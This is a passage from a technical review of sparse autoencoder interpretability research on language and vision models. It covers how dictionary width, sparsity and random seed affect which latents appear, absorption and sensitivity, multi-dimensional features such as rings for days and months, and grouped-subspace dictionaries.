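Colin and colleagues' learned directions may have a similar advantage, because the method divides the images that activate each neuron most strongly among ten directions. Grouping those images by similarity in any way would probably make the matching task easier, whether or not the groups corresponded to features of the network.

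But narrowness does not explain the AlexNet result. Participants found principal components easier to follow than neurons, even though a component has a nonzero value on almost every input and is therefore at least as broad as a neuron. This strengthens the case against neurons because the case doesn't depend only on sparse units.

### Coherence and use

Colin and colleagues call their task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without understanding why the images belong together. They also cite Zimmermann and colleagues, who could accurately predict participants' answers from the perceptual similarity of the images. The score may therefore reflect how similar the images look more than how the network works.

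Language models' judgements have the same weakness. Heap and colleagues' results for random networks suggest that a latent can be easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing.

Colin and colleagues tested whether the network uses these features by covering up each one in the images that activated it most and measuring how far the network's score for its answer fell. In the 2024 version, they concluded that ResNet50 relied significantly more on the learned directions than on neurons, except in the first block of layers. In the 2026 version, they claim only that the learned directions are "at least as decision-relevant" as neurons. The evidence that people find these directions more coherent is therefore stronger than the evidence that the network depends on them more.

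*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later version of the crowdsourcing study, notes that its scores concern the link from input to the unit's activation, and that the link from activation to output needs a different test. Interventions can test that second link. For example, when Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

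## Changing the size, sparsity and random seed of a dictionary

A latent can look coherent to human raters and still be a product of the particular dictionary it came from. Researchers can check this by training another SAE on the same activations with a different width, L0 or random seed. If the network has units of its own and SAEs find them, the same latents should appear each time.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that an SAE might identify a set of "true features" if its dictionary was large enough. But one of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters, and a larger SAE had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ASCII text. The three narrow latents may be the true features, or they may be pieces of one feature that the larger dictionary split. A researcher with only these two dictionaries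 can't tell which is the case, and a third dictionary might split the latents further.

### Width and the frequency of a concept

Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing at a much larger scale in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE with about 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million divided the concept between two, and the SAE with 34 million divided it among eleven. Widening the dictionary also added concepts. The larger SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest SAE.

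To find out which concepts get a latent, the researchers took 100–200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model each name and had it describe the five latents that fired most strongly. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

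The number of live latents can be far smaller than the dictionary's width. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, leaving roughly 12 million, so a concept needed to occur about once in 12 million tokens to have its own latent. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion to the concept's rarity as well. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so finding concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much compute.

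The rule leaves open whether a concept must be common in the network's training data or in the SAE's, because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's. A concept can also lack its own latent even though the SAE or the network represents it. An SAE with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can represent New York City by activating both. Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

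The largest dictionary thus split San Francisco across eleven latents but still did not give each London borough its own. We would expect roughly this pattern if common features compete with rare ones for latents, as in Michaud and colleagues' allocation model. It also means that no single width can match every feature in a layer, because a width that suits rare concepts may split common ones.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

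Leask and colleagues made the conjecture testable. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller units). A dictionary could have one of these properties without the others. For example, a list of all the words in a language might be complete, but it isn't atomic if letters count as smaller units.

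Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching" SAEs together. They copied a latent from a large SAE into a small one by adding its term to the small SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it a "novel latent". If the error rises, the small SAE already represented most of that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they call it a "reconstruction latent".

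They used eight SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two on Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified latents by direction. A latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data.

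By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 when this latent was inactive and by 0.77 when it fired.

Adding reconstruction latents makes the error worse, so Leask and colleagues swapped them for the old latents they were related to. They linked every pair of latents above the threshold, then replaced all the old latents in each linked group with the new ones at once. By alternating between adding novel latents and swapping groups, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step. Adding novel latents raised L0, but swapping groups lowered it on average because the wider dictionary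 needed fewer active latents to represent similar information.

The experiment shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. This is least surprising for the smallest, which had only as many latents as the layer has dimensions. The experiment can't show that every dictionary is incomplete, because each comparison reveals only what the smaller of two SAEs lacks.

The division into novel and reconstruction latents depends more on the method. Suppose an input contains only the direction d, with strength f, and the small SAE has one related latent at cosine c to d. With the activation that minimizes the error, this latent leaves a squared error of f²(1 − c²). If the researcher then adds a latent along d with value f, the old latent's contribution is surplus, and the squared error becomes f²c². Adding the latent therefore reduces the error if c² is below 1/2, or c is below about 0.71, which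 is almost exactly the threshold for GPT-2.

If three perpendicular latents each have cosine c with d, the two errors become f²(1 − 3c²) and f²(3c²), and the limit drops to 0.41. This would explain the lower threshold for Gemma if several of its latents typically jointly represent a feature, though nobody has tested this. In either case, "novel" means that more than half of a latent's contribution was missing, so the small dictionary may still have captured part of the concept.

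### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger SAE had combined them. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and rebuilt each direction from about four of them.

The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The researchers tested such decompositions on 1,000 latents by giving a language model the descriptions of each latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

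The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. So a wide dictionary contains many directions that a smaller dictionary can partly express as sums of its own directions.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the unexplained part of a typical direction is about two-thirds as long as the direction's whole deviation from the average (√0.45 = 0.67). In the direction for Einstein, that part could represent whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists, and it could be a unit of its own.

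A successful decomposition also doesn't show that the network builds the concept from those parts. A network might store Einstein as one unit and place him near other scientists because later layers treat them alike, and his direction would still decompose. One of the meta-latents for the Android operating system was for Californian cities, which are associated with Android but aren't part of the concept. The parts might also change with the meta-SAE's own width and L0.

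The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity, but both count against the idea that dictionaries converge on canonical units as they get wider. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width lets an SAE learn these units. They studied two fairly small models, with smaller SAEs than those trained on Claude, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Researchers also can't use their methods to determine which width suits a given task.

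### Latents that fail to fire

Splitting does harm mainly because the broad latent often stops firing on inputs where a narrow one fires, which is called absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) takes an example from *A is for Absorption* in which a latent for mathematics fails to fire on algebra because a latent for algebra fires instead. A researcher who reads the texts that activate the mathematics latent will find only mathematics and have no reason to suspect that algebra is missing.

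Tian and colleagues looked for such gaps by measuring sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They collected 15 activating excerpts for each latent and had a language model write ten new texts like them. The latent's score is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The language model isn't given a description of the latent, so a poor description can't lower the score.

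They applied the test to Gemma Scope SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with about 1 million. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in one of the largest dictionaries, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity also fell as the number of latents grew in seven kinds of SAE on Gemma and Pythia models.

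The new texts were generally good imitations. Raters who did not know where a text came from judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. But raters can miss the same restrictions as the language model. If a latent fires on "watermelon" only where it is the object of a verb, a new sentence with "watermelon" as its subject would look like a good match, but the latent would correctly stay inactive.

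Low sensitivity can therefore come from absorption or from a latent that follows a narrow rule nobody has noticed. Sensitivity was also higher in SAEs with a higher L0. Absorption would explain this, because an SAE that can use more latents at once gains less from representing two features with one latent. Both trends remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire.

The test also leaves out many latents. It included a latent only if 2 million tokens yielded 15 excerpts on which it fired, and it still fired on at least 90% of those excerpts after the researchers shortened them. These conditions removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million. The scores for the widest dictionaries therefore cover only a minority of latents, which fire relatively often and don't need much context. The rare latents that such wide dictionaries are meant to capture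 mostly went untested.

### The same dictionary from a different seed

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, but otherwise identical settings, shared as few as 30% of their latents. If SAEs found a unique set of units, changing the seed would change at most their order in the dictionary. The 30% figure could mean that most latents are noise, or that a minority of them vary and the matching rule is strict, so later researchers measured how often each latent reappears across seeds.

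Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% or so fell in between.

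Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a substring 39% of the time, as in "words starting with 'Div'", compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned a phrase 32% of the time, compared with 4% for unstable ones. Removing unstable latents also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents in this comparison because those latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

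More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE and its L0 made a larger difference, as these results for dictionaries of the same width show.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
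| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

More accurate SAEs tended to be less stable, though the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 was as accurate as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

A latent can be stable across seeds and still be wrong. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on data with planted features, setting L0 too low made latents mix correlated features. The correlations come from the data, not the seed, so every run could produce the same mixture. A researcher who chose L0 by stability alone might therefore prefer a dictionary with these mixed latents.

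Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automated descriptions often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found few stable latents.

### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

A latent may fail to reappear because the new dictionary has nothing in that region of activation space, or because it covers the region with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation often applies. They found that the main directions summarising the unstable latents of one SAE summarised those of other SAEs almost as well. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one dictionary worked about equally well in another.

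They reproduced the effect with planted features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and another twenty lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but latents in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A random direction in a plane also has a 25% chance of a cosine above 0.7 with any given direction in that plane. The SAEs found the same plane but divided it differently. An analyst who counted matching latents would conclude that the SAEs had missed this part of the data, although they had missed it only at the scale of single directions.

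The region in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. By the study's measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents spread over 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. A region this large doesn't identify particular multi-dimensional features such as a ring. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the planted example shows how unstable latents can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises that way.

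Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single dictionary, which would remove the need to train several. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and three seeds on Pythia-70m. For each latent, they computed crowding, the average cosine between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a dense region seems to leave more ways to choose directions. Crowding alone predicted which latents were stable with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency. Six statistics together reached 0.87.

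In a crowded region, a latent might pass the cosine test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when latents fire. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best match reached at most 0.03. They take this as evidence against the shared-subspace account, under which a new SAE might contain a nearby direction instead of the same latent.

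However, their test covers stable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues use the account to explain unstable ones. Both can be right if stable latents in dense regions are the same from seed to seed, while unstable latents divide up other regions differently each time. Comparing the activity of whole groups of unstable latents, rather than matched pairs, would test the disputed part of the account more directly.

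Both studies found that fewer latents are stable at higher L0. In Pythia-70m, 64% of latents were stable at an L0 of 64, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most of the latents at 256 were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents can rebuild a vector in many different ways. Both studies also trained every SAE on the data in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries more similar than they otherwise would be.

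An unstable latent can still be important. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes five latents, from a model that predicts the structure of proteins, that fell below the paper's cutoff for stability. Four fired on amino acids that bind zinc, and the fifth fired on a histidine within a three-amino-acid motif found in enzymes called kinases. Protein databases confirmed these descriptions. The kinase motif was 114 times as common among the histidines that activated the fifth latent as among histidines in general.

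Jedryszek and Crook then tested whether the five latents belonged to subspaces that recurred across seeds. Their average score was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that track single amino acids, and was no higher than the score for latents that had failed a test of interpretability. This is only weak evidence against the shared-subspace account, because there were just five latents and the result depends on how the researchers grouped them. The SAEs also had an L0 of 256 in a layer of 384 dimensions, and the Pythia results suggest that an L0 this high would make most latents unstable regardless of what they represented.

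### Dictionaries that hold several widths

If each width captures some features and divides others, a dictionary might do better by containing several widths at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues applied this idea in the Matryoshka SAE, presented in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). For a dictionary of 10,000 latents, training might minimize the sum of the errors from reconstructing each input with the first 100 latents, with the first 1,000, and with all 10,000.

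The arrangement removes some of the training pressure toward absorption. If a latent for mathematics is among the first 100 and a latent for algebra comes later, the first 100 must reconstruct texts about algebra without the algebra latent. The error at that level would increase if the mathematics latent didn't fire on those texts. Training therefore favors broad latents that keep firing after narrow ones appear.

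The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs solve the problems of width is mixed. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as width increased in seven kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and colleagues' experiments with planted features suggest that the small inner dictionaries tend to mix correlated features because they have fewer latents than there are features.

Nesting may still make dictionaries more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design called HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several L0 values. In that dictionary, 2.8% of latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% in an ordinary TopK SAE at the same L0, but it explained slightly less of the variance (87.6% compared with 89.2%).

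They avoided this drawback by pooling latents from several seeds. After removing near-duplicates, they built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as the original SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But the extra training pushed some latents back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction even though no particular one is necessary.

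### The claim that unique units exist

A more ambitious reply is that SAEs can find unique units under the right conditions. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines "atoms" as directions that can reconstruct every activation vector, with only a few active at a time and little overlap between any two. It measures overlap after rescaling activation space, on the grounds that a network could stretch or skew this space and compensate in its output weights without behaving differently.

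Hu and colleagues base their test of stability on a theorem about sparse sums. If every pair of directions in a dictionary overlaps by less than 1/(2K − 1), then no vector can be written as two different sums of at most K directions. With ten active directions, the overlap must stay below 1/19, or about 0.05. Some overlaps and active counts in real dictionaries don't meet this condition, so they report roughly what share does.

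Neurons reconstruct activations perfectly by definition, but their stability was only 0.5%. Learned features had a stability of 68.2% and explained 48.8% of the variance. Across three models, SAEs with thresholds, trained on the activations for names of people, places and other entities, reached 99.8% stability and explained 99.9% of the variance. A language model judge, with manual checks, also rated their features as more consistent in meaning than neurons or the other learned features.

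These results don't contradict the seed studies, because "stability" means something different here. The theorem guarantees that each vector has only one sparse explanation in a given dictionary, but it doesn't rule out other dictionaries that could explain the data. Another theorem in the paper shows that an SAE with the right weights would reconstruct the activations from the true atoms, but training may not find those weights every time. Uniqueness in Leask and colleagues' sense would require separately trained SAEs to learn the same directions.

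The accuracy also depends on matching the width of the SAE to the amount of data. In Gemma 2 2B, larger sets of activation vectors needed wider dictionaries for nearly perfect reconstruction. Hu and colleagues reason that this is because more data contain more atoms. Memorisation would produce a similar pattern, since in the extreme case a dictionary could have one latent per data point. Testing the dictionary on entities it has never seen could distinguish the two explanations, because a dictionary of atoms should also reconstruct these entities, while a dictionary of memorised examples should do much worse on them.

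Smith (2024), in the essay *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, questions the unproven assumption that a network's activity is made of atoms. If a search fails to find the same units twice, the method may be too weak to recover atoms that exist, or there may be several equally good ways to divide the activity and no fact about which is correct.

Leask and colleagues, crediting Smith, give an example with three colours and three shapes. The activations alone may not show whether the right number of latents is six, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. How later layers use the activations might show which is right. If those layers process colour the same way for every shape, changing the colour part of the vector should have the same effect for a blue square as for a blue circle. If they respond to each combination separately, the effects could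 differ.

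## Features that occupy several dimensions in trained models

In the example of coloured shapes, colour and shape can each have their own part of the activation vector because one can change without the other. The ring of months can't be divided this way, because changing only one of a point's two coordinates usually moves it off the ring. Activation vectors that span two dimensions may contain a single feature like this or two separate ones, so researchers need a way to tell these cases apart.

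### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes divides it into two simpler features. Suppose a rotation gives two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if it meets either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
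- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of those cases b stays fixed. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A continuous ring meets neither condition. If its radius is 1 and the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. A straight line crosses the ring at most twice, so no line contains a sizeable share of it. But seven exact points for the days of the week would strictly count as a mixture, because a line can pass through two of them. Whether the days form one feature therefore depends partly on whether the network also uses the space between the points.

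Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One measures how much information the first coordinate gives about the second, at the rotation where it gives least. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A high first score and a low second score suggest an irreducible feature. Both scores describe only how the activations are distributed, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't test how the network uses the feature.

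### Rings for days and months

Engels and colleagues used feature splitting to search for such features, since latents that share a ring should have similar directions. They grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by how similar their directions were, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the results. One cluster contained days of the week, another months, and a third years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. They also found rings for days and months in SAEs on Mistral 7B.

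The rings usually appeared in a cluster's second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which also determined the ring's radius, so the whole structure is closer to a cone.

To test whether models use the rings, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a ring without being able to use it for this task.

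For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear map from the first five principal components of the activations to a circle. They moved the activation to the point on the circle for another day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day or month.

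Moving the point was also usually more effective than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is less informative because the five-component test left the rest of the vector unchanged, so other information about the original day could still influence the answer. Setting the rest to its average removes that information. The experiment therefore shows that the plane is enough to set the day, but not that the model normally uses only that plane to determine the day.

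Two further tests support treating the ring as one unit. When the researchers moved the activation to many positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". These landed closer to Sunday and Tuesday respectively, so the space between the days is also meaningful.

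In layer 8, the plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as the one from labelled prompts, with results of −2.01 and −2.58. These figures are the original answer's score minus the intended answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger intervention. Applied in layer 6, the same SAE plane gave −2.32 and the labelled plane 0.03. The grouped latents had identified a plane that worked across nearby layers, even though no single latent represented the ring.

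### A curve that tracks position in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complicated curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so none of these quantities is explicit in its input.

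A linear regression on an early layer's activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the count's representation occupies more than one dimension. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. In the first three, the curve looked like a helix. Height along a helix's axis rises steadily as the curve winds around it, so a probe that reads only the height predicts the count well but misses the rest of the shape.

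The extra dimensions help the model distinguish neighbouring counts. If the counts were evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale activation vectors before many of their operations, which would push the larger counts closer together. Arranging the counts along a curve can keep neighbours apart without making any vector very long. Using 150 perpendicular directions would separate them too, but would use far more of the layer's dimensions.

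A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. At each line break, the model stores the line's width on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product of the two vectors is then largest when the line is nearly full. With one dimension each, the product would be the count multiplied by the width, which rises with the count and has no peak at the end of the line.

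Because the curve is fitted into six dimensions, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. A probe along the direction for one count therefore also responds weakly to some distant counts.

Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this subspace. Removing it had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing a subspace can also damage other features stored there, but Gurnee and colleagues were less concerned about this here because the character count is active on most tokens, so it is less suited to superposition.

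Ten of the crosscoder's 10 million latents covered the whole curve. Each fired over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Two or three latents were active at a time, and the ten together reconstructed the 150 average vectors closely, though the reconstructed curve had slight kinks near the latents' directions. A single latent therefore gives a rough position, which can be made more exact by comparing the strengths of neighbouring latents.

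Three dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. This is evidence against the worry in Michaud and colleagues' model that a wide dictionary will keep adding latents to a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, anchors the latents. Some splitting did occur, but it divided the count by a second variable rather than into finer steps. Three latents covered the same range of about 20–45 characters, but one fired at all line widths, another mainly for long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

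Gurnee and colleagues also found the curve through the latents. They had first trained one-dimensional regression probes, with little success, partly because they had not yet separated the current count from the line width. From the latents, they learned which quantities to look for. But they argue that explaining the computation through separate latents carries a "complexity tax", since a rotation of one curve becomes many interactions between small pieces.

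No simple formula fits the whole curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a base model's activations with an ideal helix. The helix fitted well for counts of 20–150 (R² = 0.69), but R² fell to 0.18 when the range extended to 300. Even within the shorter range, removing the helix's three dimensions had little effect on line breaking. The model may also represent the count elsewhere, or it may depend on parts of the curve that the ideal helix leaves out.

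### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Engels and colleagues had to group the latents after training, but Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the dictionary. Their encoder produces a vector of several numbers for each group, and the norm of this vector measures how strongly the group responds. The dictionary keeps the groups with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining group then uses all its numbers to reconstruct a vector in its own subspace.

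The researchers choose a maximum size for the groups, and a penalty can reduce the number of dimensions each group uses. A group's encoder and decoder together form a matrix, and the penalty is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix passes on activity in different directions. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking directions that contribute little to the reconstruction, so a group that needs only two dimensions can leave the others nearly unused.

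Dalili and Mahdavi compared two dictionaries for Mistral 7B, their own with 4,096 groups of eight directions each and the 65,536-latent SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. They selected the latents and groups that fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month's name but on fewer than 1% of other tokens, which gave 77 latents and 8 groups. The 12 latents that dominated the representation of months supplied 28% of the selected latents' activation, while two groups supplied 67% of the selected groups'. One of these two groups contained all 12 months, arranged in a ring in calendar order.

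Comparing 77 latents with 8 groups exaggerates the difference, because the 8 groups contain 64 directions and make up a larger share of their dictionary (0.20%) than the latents do of theirs (0.12%). The shares of activation are more informative. If all the selected units had contributed equally, the 12 latents would have supplied 16% of the activation and the two groups 25%, so activation was more concentrated in the groups. The complete ring inside one group is even stronger evidence, because it shows that the group preserved the arrangement of the months.

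Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the groups affect the model's output. Mistral usually completes "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" with a weekday. When they removed the weekday group's subspace from the activation at "Monday", the probability of a weekday fell from 90% to 45%. Removing another group's subspace or a random one of the same size left the probability at 88% or more.

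A comparison on GPT-2 matched the dictionaries more closely. Each had 24,576 directions, a target L0 of 120 and the same amount of training data. The grouped dictionary had six directions per group. The first row of the table shows how well the model predicts text from the reconstructed activations, on a scale where 100% equals its performance with the original activations and 0% equals its performance with the activations set to zero. Absorption here measures how much other latents contribute where a feature's main latents fall short.

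| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from reconstructions | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, families such as weekdays | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of automated explanations | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The grouped dictionary had the lowest absorption but lost more predictive performance than BatchTopK (1.3% compared with 0.3%). Its groups were also harder to explain, possibly because one description has to cover several values of a feature.

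The difference in reconstruction matters when comparing absorption. At similar reconstruction quality, a Matryoshka SAE can nearly match the grouped dictionary's absorption for families with a quarter as many active directions. In smaller dictionaries, with 12,288 directions, a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 30 scored 98.7% on prediction and had 26.5% absorption for families. The grouped dictionary, with an L0 of 120, scored 98.5% and had 25.5% absorption.

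The groups kept an advantage in a different test, which measured whether the units that detect a family also identify its members. A classifier using one group from the larger dictionary identified the member, such as which weekday a text mentioned, with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best SAE. However, the test included only units that fired on at least half of a family's examples. This would normally exclude a latent for Tuesday alone, even though it would help identify the day. The result shows that one group can represent both the family and its members, but it understates how well an SAE's latents can identify members together.

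Some groups may also be too large. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions within its six dimensions. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, this looks more like a mixture of features than one irreducible feature. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't identify meaningful axes within it, and that they often had to interpret groups by hand.

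### The geometry that each dictionary assumes

Groups replace one assumption about the shape of features with another. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design makes such an assumption through its encoder, which determines the shape of the region in activation space where a latent can fire. A latent can match a concept only if the concept's activation vectors fill a region of that shape.

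A ReLU latent fires only for activation vectors on one side of a flat boundary, so no single ReLU latent can isolate a concept whose vectors are surrounded by those of other concepts. In a TopK SAE whose encoder has no offsets, lengthening an activation vector doesn't change which latents are strongest, so the same latents fire for two concepts that share a direction and differ only in magnitude. The grouped dictionary has the same limitation because it ranks its groups by strength.

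On this view, an SAE may miss a feature because of its own design, not because the network lacks it. Hindupur and colleagues therefore propose designing encoders to suit what researchers already know about the data. But researchers often use an SAE because they don't yet know how the concepts are arranged.

The decoder also makes an assumption about how concepts are represented. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish dictionaries that treat concepts as directions, which have to span a manifold, from those that treat concepts as points, which place landmarks along it. Connecting nearby landmarks recovers the manifold's shape. The ten latents for line position come from a dictionary of directions but behave much like landmarks.

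### A structure shared by many features

A structure in activation space can also be larger than any one feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for the representations that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation vector affects the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. If u is the vector of weights that turns the final activation vector into a score for a particular token, uJ is a direction in the earlier layer. On average, activity along this direction makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

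The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so these directions may together span the whole space. The paper therefore defines its "J-space" as the set of vectors built from only a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. J-space is a collection of many small cones, so a probe that reads one fixed subspace would not match its shape.

The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. For vectors that represent single concepts, its median share was 6–7%, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Yet this part largely determined what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the representation of its choice for another. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space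 part, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. The smaller effect disappeared when they kept the J-space from changing in response.

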